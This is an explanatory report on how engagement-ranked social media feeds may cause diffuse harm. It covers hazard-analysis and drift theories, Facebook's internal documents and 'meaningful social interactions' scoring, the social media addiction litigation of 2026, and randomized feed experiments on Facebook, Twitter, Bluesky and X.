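The analysts begin by naming losses and hazards. Suppose the loss is additional cases of depression. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions, so analysts can look for it before any harm occurs. In this example, the hazard is that a ranking worsens mood and nobody who could change it knows. Engineers developed STPA to prevent deaths and damage, but *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) counts any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss. Its analysis of image generators includes losses of creativity and diversity.

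Next they draw the control structure, which for the feed means the two loops above and any regulator that oversees the company. Then they take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For the product team's decision to change the ranking, the answers might be these:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The team takes it | The new ranking holds attention better and worsens mood |
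| The team does not take it | A ranking that worsens mood stays in place |
| The team takes it at the wrong time | The team changes the ranking again before anyone can measure the effect of the last change |
| The team stops too soon or goes on too long | The team tries a gentler ranking for a month, then drops it because viewing time falls |

In the last step, the analysts ask how each of these could come about. In the third row, for example, mood might take a year to respond while the team changes the ranking every week. By the time the first result arrived, the team would have made 52 changes, and nobody could tell which of them mattered. The analysts would therefore require that somebody be able to compare mood under the old and new rankings for a full year. They could leave the method to the team, which might slow its changes or keep some users on the old ranking.

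*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in existing systems. Catching these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot dealt with the reliability of online services, where a company soon notices a failure, so it is only indirect evidence that STPA would catch a diffuse harm.

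STPA also cannot show whether the feed worsens mood, or by how much, and it covers only the losses that somebody thought to list. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on who takes part, and say that having a sociologist on the team helped. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically consult designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. That list does not include ordinary users, though they could not report a change too small to feel.

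### Why the measurement stays missing

A control diagram can show where a measurement is missing, but not why a company leaves it missing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It identifies four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and argues that all four now operate together in AI laboratories.

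One is production pressure. Companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous, when those who want the release should have to prove that it is safe. Another is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way hierarchy and the division of labour keep information from people who could act on it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who quit and complained publicly that their employers put products before safety. Independent oversight is also weak, because the laboratories write, run and enforce their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

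The remaining mechanism, false assurance from past success, probably matters most for diffuse harm. When a model passes its tests and no disaster follows, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. At NASA, 14 safe returns with damaged O-rings did provide some evidence, though weak, against a high risk of disaster.

A day without a visible disaster is practically no evidence about whether the feed is harmful. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The chance of such a day is practically 1 whether the feed slightly worsens mood or is harmless, so even 1,000 of them leave the odds almost unchanged.

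Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since staff departures and revised safety policies would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether policies change in response to new safety findings, which would point to learning, or to competitors' moves, which would point to normalising risk. They leave that test to future work. Perrow's objection about selection also applies, because all three of their cases ended in disaster. Their main concern is catastrophic failures of powerful models, so applying their mechanisms to a feed is a further step, though a reasonable one.

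Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider set of disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two classes.) They describe six lessons they think the AI industry has not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

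Their example of bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test showed that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. They also mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", which is weak evidence of what staff could report.

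Two of their other examples come closer to diffuse harm. A US healthcare algorithm measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, are mostly far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US regulator issued a formal alert only in 2021. Researchers had to compare groups of patients to find either problem, because a single patient's score or reading would not have revealed it.

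Kroll and colleagues also describe a case in which software companies do restrain themselves. Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree with managers in advance how much failure is tolerable. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once outages have used up this "error budget", the team can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but the company makes that difficult and expects a written review afterwards.

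This works largely because outages damage the company's reputation. A company that loses nothing when its users' mood worsens has little reason to set a budget for that. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

### Where the analogy breaks

Snook measured drift from written orders, and Vaughan measured it from a design that called for no damage to the O-rings. A company that runs a feed may have no written limit on how far it can worsen its users' mood, so no engineer has to sign a waiver. Barkett and colleagues observe that a new industry has no mature standard, so common practice becomes the standard. They propose that outsiders follow the revisions to a laboratory's published safety policy, but outsiders can't use the policy to measure drift on users' mood if it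 never mentioned the subject.

The classic cases also involved technology that changed slowly. The jackscrew on an MD-80 was much the same part in 1996 as in 1985, so it makes sense to compare the lubrication intervals. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) lists constant updates to data and models among the ways AI differs from other technologies. In case studies by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, losses could arise when retraining, updates or new uses outpaced the safeguards. STPA does not usually consider this because engineers have mostly applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. A hazard analysis of a feed can therefore be out of date within weeks. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, also found it difficult to fit such methods into the fast-paced culture of the machine-learning industry.

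Another difference is that the people harmed are outside the organisation. Airline passengers are outsiders too, but pilots share their danger and nobody overlooks a crash. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of how US AI companies consult outsiders. It found that companies mostly looked for commercially relevant concerns, consulted them late and rarely included affected people who did not use the product.

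Rasmussen's boundary of safe performance also fits badly, because even the smallest shift in everyone's mood may do harm, leaving the company no safety margin to use up. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.01 SD among 100 million users would put about 54,500 more people past the threshold, roughly a third as many as a shift of 0.03 SD would.

### Crises without a trigger

Research on "creeping crises" comes closest to a theory of slow harm without a trigger. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) classifies crises by how quickly they begin and end. Turner's disasters would mostly count as "cathartic", since they build up slowly and culminate in one event. A creeping crisis also begins slowly but has no clear end. It threatens values or systems on which a society depends, gives early signs, and receives uneven attention and too little action. The paper's examples include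 antibiotic resistance, climate change and the growth of social media.

In their account, a threat and the attention it receives develop separately. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, and they say the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only after his death. Doctors learned almost nothing new about the disease from it, but it made people pay attention. A leaked document or a lawsuit could likewise draw attention to a diffuse harm that has not itself changed.

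Boin and colleagues also explain why attention may fade before anyone deals with the cause. Authorities often treat a symptom, which makes the problem look solved. The company behind the feed might remove a notorious post or add a helpline link while the ranking keeps worsening average mood. Policymakers may never notice a threat that nobody measures. A society may also recognise a threat and still choose to live with it, because many people depend on whatever produces it.

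However, Boin and colleagues offer a working definition and research questions, not tested predictions. Most of their examples are problems that people had already recognised, so the examples cannot show how often slow threats pass unnoticed. Their definition also requires warning events, which the feed may not produce. Attention does not show whether a harm is real, because people also worry about things for which there is no evidence, such as the paper's examples of UFOs and predatory clowns.

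### What carries over

Drift theory's explanation of why people keep moving in one direction applies even when nothing crashes. A product team can measure how much each change adds to viewing time but not how it affects mood, much as an airline could measure the savings from a longer maintenance interval but not the loss of safety. Theories of scattered information also apply, because the people who study users' wellbeing may not be the ones who set the ranking. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was at NASA.

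Reason's and Snook's accounts of how the process ends do not fit the feed. In Reason's model, harm occurs when the holes in several defences line up, but with the feed, small amounts of damage can pass through the same hole every day. Snook's cycle requires a moment when separate groups suddenly depend on each other, and the feed may never produce such a moment.

The absence of a crash also removes the usual way of learning from failure. After a crash, investigators can demand records and examine wreckage. When harm is diffuse, no single event forces an investigation, so somebody has to decide to start one. Much of the evidence will then be what the company chose to measure and what its staff wrote to each other about the results.

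## What did the companies running engagement-ranked feeds know, and when?

Facebook is the best-documented case. In 2021 lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave company documents to the US financial regulator and to Congress, and journalists reported their contents. Lawsuits against Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, have since revealed more. These sources are not equally reliable. An internal document shows what an employee wrote at the time, but the employee may have been wrong. An allegation is a claim one side's lawyers make to a court. A finding is what a jury or judge decided after hearing both sides, and a higher court may still overturn it.

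### A ranking meant to do good

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its main feed would favour posts that got friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing than contact with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, describes a motive that the company publicised less, the fear among staff that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In a training video, an employee said Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, but also said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

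Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It scored the interactions that a post set off, and the company then ordered the feed to produce as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "haha" or "angry"), or reshare without added text | 5 |
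| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Roughly, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. The company could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

If all the interactions came from strangers, a recipe with 200 likes and two significant comments would score (200 + 60) × 0.3, or 78 points. A political taunt with 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 significant comments would score (20 + 150 + 1,200) × 0.3, or 411. The comment "You are a complete idiot" has five different words, so it adds as many points as a kind comment of the same length.

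Staff had little more than a month to choose the point values. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn 30 points. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had also run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, noticed that the surveys had apparently not asked about the content of the posts or comments. Facebook had apparently not asked people whether the interactions its formula rewarded were friendly.

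### What staff learned in the first year

By August 2018 the change was working for the business. The fall in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, according to an internal review that Metz quotes.

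That same summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. So the company already had evidence that people could keep returning to a feed they liked less.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

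But in November a Facebook researcher found something similar in the company's own data. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and a look at 13 other popular publishers and sites suggested the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a provocative article might attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other. The researcher nevertheless concluded that the incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission", and that some publishers would profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

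In April 2019 two researchers reported what political parties had told Facebook about its new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning", and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

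These reports are good evidence of what Facebook's staff had heard, but weaker evidence of what the feed had done. A political party whose messages have become more hostile has an obvious reason to blame someone else, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that the percentage of insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. Nobody had a baseline showing what would have happened without the ranking change. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. That is fair, but a ranking change can worsen divisions it did not start.

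### Fixes adopted and refused

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, and the company adopted some of them.

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Reduce the spread of reshared posts whose original author the viewer neither knows nor follows | Staff later concentrated on a related part of the ranking |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, stop favouring those likely to set off long chains of resharing | Adopted |
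| April 2020 | Extend that change to other subjects | Zuckerberg declined a broad launch |
| September 2020 | Cut the "angry" reaction, already down to 1.5 points, to zero, and ignore deleted comments | Planned for about 1 October |
| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Facebook gradually expanded its tests |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on the proposal to extend the change. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues afterwards. He was open to a test, she said, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI ..." Early tests of the narrower change had already shown that it helped reduce false content. By April 2020, Facebook's staff had described the problem and tried a remedy, and Zuckerberg had the power to apply it.

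The "angry" reaction got a stricter fix, partly for the sake of appearances. In a July 2020 document, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable".

Lars Backstrom, the vice president responsible for ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. He said the company made the 2021 change because the disadvantages of engagement measures now outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

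### Project Mercury

Project Mercury studied how users felt, whereas the internal reports of 2018 and 2019 were mostly about what publishers and parties posted. Outsiders know about the project largely from a November 2025 court filing by lawyers for US school districts that are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, describes it as a 2020 project in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen, but Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) dates its start to 2019.

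According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing, and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. They quote one researcher as insisting that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another as worrying that silence would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

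The documents quoted in the filing did not become public with it, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The quotations are therefore one side's selection, and Meta called them cherry-picked.

Its scientific objection deserves more attention. Stone said the study was a pilot, designed to find out whether researchers could overcome participants' expectations, and that it had failed. People who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped. Suppose that leaving Facebook for a week has no real effect on mood. If 60% of participants expect to feel better and therefore report an improvement of 0.2 SD, while the rest report no change, the study will find an average improvement of 0.12 SD. Assigning people to the two groups at random does not remove the problem, because nobody can give up Facebook without noticing. (Published experiments of this kind face the same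 difficulty, as the next section describes.)

If Stone is right, the result cannot show whether Facebook was harmful or harmless, or how large any harm was. His account explains why Meta stopped the study better than why it kept quiet, since researchers can publish a failed pilot and say what went wrong. His claim about people who believed Facebook was bad for them suggests that Meta knew what participants expected. If so, its data could show whether those who expected no benefit also felt better.

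The same dispute affects the allegation that Meta misled Congress. Its statement that it had no way to quantify the harm was misleading if its leaders thought the study was sound, but could have been honest if they thought it was worthless. The quoted findings also aren't specific to teenage girls, and because participants gave up Facebook entirely for a week, the study measured the effect of the whole product, including messages from friends, rather than the effect of the ranking.

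### What two juries decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to find that the companies were the sole cause. The defence pointed to records of abuse at home and to the fact that her therapist had never noted social media as a factor. Instagram's owner, Meta, has to pay 70% of the award, and YouTube's owner, Google, the rest.

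Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications because Section 230, a US law, largely protects companies from liability for what their users post. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case about children's exposure to sexual predators. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, which comes to $5,000 each, so the total is based on the number of violations and doesn't measure how many children were harmed.

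Neither verdict establishes how these products affect a population. Kaley's jury heard about one person. Lawyers have a strong incentive to choose plaintiffs who used the apps heavily and became seriously ill, so test cases have the selection problem that Perrow found in accident investigations. If Instagram badly harmed one teenager in 1,000 and slightly cheered up the others, the verdict in Kaley's case could be correct even though average mood had improved.

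The more worrying possibility is the reverse, in which a court that hears one person at a time rejects every claim against a feed that really did cause harm. In the earlier example of a feed with 100 million users, the feed caused 167,000 of the 2.44 million cases past the threshold, or about 7%. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, so on those statistics alone all 2.44 million people would lose.

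New Mexico sued Meta on behalf of its whole population. In August 2026, after a second phase of the case, a judge ruled that the design of Facebook and Instagram had helped raise young people's rates of depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm, as well as their risk of suicide. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that $420 million of the award is for treatment and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. The ruling went further than either jury had. But the judge relied on evidence presented by two opposing sides, and the cost of treatment doesn't show how many young people would have stayed well without Instagram. Meta said it would appeal.

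### Where the cases stand

The Los Angeles trial judge refused in June to overturn Kaley's verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, ABC News reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Her case was a test case for about 2,000 others that parents and school districts had brought. The number has apparently grown. *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit October 2026* (Levine, 2026) gives 3,824 cases pending on 1 October, but the site that published it carries advertising for lawyers, and the two counts may not cover the same courts.

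Few of these cases have reached a jury. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July a Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled with him. At the start of November a trial over two more teenagers was about to open in Los Angeles. All four companies settled on confidential terms, the last on the morning of 2 November, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). One critic told Bansal that Snap was afraid of what its internal documents would reveal. That may be so, but fear of an unsympathetic jury would also be enough to explain the settlement.

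The largest settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also accepted daily time limits for children, a ban on push notifications during school hours, and restrictions on features such as "like" counts. The states got changes to the product that a verdict might not have brought, but the trial ended before Zuckerberg testified, and the public lost a chance to see both sides' evidence tested.

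A separate New Mexico case led to a much larger judgment, of $25 billion, in October. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the case concerned misleading statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech.

### Which failure was it?

| Episode | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the new ranking, January 2018 | Internal documents | Unmeasured: the surveys apparently did not cover the tone of posts and comments |
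| Reports on outrage, 2018–2019 | Internal documents | Staff recognised the problem, but its effect on readers was still unmeasured |
| Proposal for a wider fix, April 2020 | One manager's note of a meeting | Not acted on, except for civic and health posts and in a few countries |
| Project Mercury | Disputed allegation that quotes internal documents | Not acted on if the study was sound, unmeasured if Meta is right |
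| Kaley's case | Jury finding, under appeal | Not acted on: the companies failed to warn users |
| New Mexico's case | Findings by a jury and a judge | Not acted on, and Meta misled the public |

No row has "unrecognised" as its main failure, because Facebook's researchers saw the trouble with outrage within a year. People outside the company did not recognise it. Readers of the feed could not see how many points an angry comment earned, and Polish voters had no way to know that a party blamed its tone on Facebook's formula. Some members of a society may know a good deal about a harm that the society as a whole fails to notice.

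Nearly all of this evidence concerns Meta, perhaps partly because its staff studied and wrote down so much. The school districts' allegations against the other companies are less detailed, and Google says YouTube is a streaming service that people do not use to catch up with friends.

### Drift or conflict of interest?

Drift and conflict of interest can both leave a harmful ranking in place. Unlike people in a drifting organisation, decision-makers with a conflict of interest can see the danger, or could easily check for it, but they benefit from leaving the ranking unchanged.

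The launch looks mostly like drift. Its stated purpose was to improve wellbeing, and the staff who set the values seem to have tried to find out what users cared about. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. The belief that users will leave anything that is bad for them also seems sincere. It appears in the training video, and Zuckerberg repeated it to Kaley's jury in 2026, when he asked why people would "keep using the product" if it gave them a bad experience. Facebook's own survey results had contradicted that belief almost eight years earlier.

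Facebook responded faster to a loss of users than to the outrage problem. In April 2018 it found that the new ranking was reducing the number of Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. The first fix for the outrage problem came almost a year and a half after the November 2018 memo and covered only some subjects. This difference hints at something other than drift, but drift would produce it too, because a company can see a loss of users on a chart the next morning, whereas outrage takes months of research to detect.

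Stepanov's note is better evidence because it gives a reason for the refusal. By her account, Zuckerberg objected to a loss of MSI, and did not argue that the harm was unproven or that the fix would fail. Hagey and Horwitz take this to mean that he put engagement first, and they are probably right, but he could also have defended MSI in good faith if he believed it measured what was good for users. That was its official role, and the company still maintained in 2021 that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative, as Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports.

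By 2020 that belief was hard to justify. Users had told Facebook that their feeds were worse, and political parties had said they were posting more attacks because attacks scored well. In early 2019 the ranking team had also judged MSI by whether it was still good for "growing sessions", meaning visits to the app, a business test. Using a single number for both users' welfare and the company's growth made it easy to miss when the two diverged. So drift explains the launch fairly well, and a conflict of interest explains more of what happened from 2020 onwards. Meta disputes the school districts' allegation that it blocked tests of safety features because they might reduce growth. If the districts can prove it, drift will explain little of that episode.

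Correcting drift requires better information. Facebook could have measured the tone of conversations from the start, set a date to review the point values, and written down how much deterioration it would accept. None of that would have changed the decision of April 2020, because Facebook already had the information by then. The problem was a conflict of interest, and addressing that requires giving someone else a say in the decision or changing its consequences for whoever makes it.

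Courts can change a company's costs, but individual awards barely do. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so its $4.2 million share of Kaley's award equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The $17 billion settlement equals about a month of revenue, which is large enough for a board to notice.

Companies also learn from lawsuits that a jury may see their candid memos. A company can respond by making its product safer or by no longer commissioning studies like Project Mercury. Stopping the research is cheaper, but it would leave unmeasured the harms that the company would otherwise have known about. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to measure and disclose, which a later section discusses.

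## What have experiments found that ranked feeds do to their users?

Facebook's internal evidence about its ranking didn't show what would have happened with a different feed. Researchers can estimate this by randomly assigning people to different feeds, because outside events should then affect each group about equally.

Many of these experiments compare a ranked feed with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. To study political effects, researchers usually measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. They mainly use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

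### Taking the ranking away

Meta ran the best-known experiments around the 2020 US presidential election, with unpaid outside academics and no right to block the results. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to evaluate the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

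In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, and according to Iyer, they did not differ significantly from the control group in affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, knowledge of the news or turnout.

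Other experiments in the project had similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, those users saw less political news but were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users that cut the content they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes.

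Guess and colleagues suggested several reasons why a feed could change so much and attitudes so little. Three months may be too short, and the United States in an election year may be unusual. Users with a chronological feed also kept seeing posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked. (This is a case of interference, which the next section takes up.)

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, raised a different objection, which was that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes that Meta made to the ranked feed around the election. Some of these changes made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The control group's ranked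 feed therefore showed less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected this result. For every 100 posts from untrustworthy sources in a chronological feed, the results that Guess and colleagues reported imply about 59 in a ranked feed of the same length. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78, filtering out 22% of such posts rather than 41%. The real correction is uncertain, because the changes covered only some of the three months and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

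This criticism is stronger for the findings about what people saw than for those about what they came to think. Bagchi and colleagues say only that some of the other results may not hold up if somebody repeats the experiment under the ordinary ranking. They also point out that Guess and colleagues had to declare their plans before they began, while a platform does not have to register changes to its ranking. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

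### What the ranking selects

Even if users' attitudes stay the same, the ranking may fill their feeds with things they would rather not see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all of them in random order.

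| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
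| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last row is the biggest problem for a company that treats engagement as a sign of satisfaction. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet users valued the political tweets the ranked feed chose less than those the chronological feed would have shown them.

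These effects can't be compared with the 0.03 SD shift in the earlier example of the feed, though they look far bigger, because Milli and colleagues measured differences between tweets and asked readers how they felt right after each one. A reader who feels worse about the other party after a tweet may have returned to their earlier opinion a month later. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects last. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

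They also simulated a feed made up of the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. Choosing tweets this way would therefore make feeds less angry and hostile but might also make them more one-sided.

One weakness of this study is that outsiders cannot control Twitter's ranking. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University avoided it by using Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed. The team built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one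 increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently. The third feed limited the influence of very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, and the team's feed only imitated the big platforms' feeds, so the percentages may not apply to Facebook or X. The direction of the effects agrees with the results from Twitter, and with the fall in uncivil content when Facebook users got a chronological feed.

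### Switching it on is different from switching it off

Guess and colleagues removed the ranking for people who had used ranked feeds for years. Their experiment tested whether removing it helps now, and may reveal little about how the ranking affected people when they first got it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing the ranking and introducing it.

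In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited American users, recorded which feed each person already had, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had started with the ranked feed, so for them the experiment tested the effect of switching it off. The evidence on switching it on comes from the other 1,206, who had started with the chronological feed.

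| Outcome | Ranking switched on (SD) | Ranking switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the others was. If switching it off undid the political effects, the figures in the second column would be around −0.1. They are instead close to zero and come from about three times as many people, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the lack of a reversal.

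Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts that people follow. They had a second browser extension record up to 100 posts from each of a participant's two feeds, and they also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. The process seems to work like this:

1. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts that the user does not follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and conservative posts were about 20% more common.
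2. Some users follow the new accounts. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account afterwards, against 8.0% of those who stayed.
3. A chronological feed shows whatever the user follows. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

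So much of the ranking's effect remains after a user switches it off. This could help explain Guess and colleagues' result on Facebook, where both the control group and the chronological-feed group had built up their friends and pages under the ranking. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is right for Facebook. X is more political than Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that X's effects may depend on its owner's preferences.

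The people who used the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it, since X shows the ranked one by default. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. The result held after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but people who opt out of the ranked feed may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

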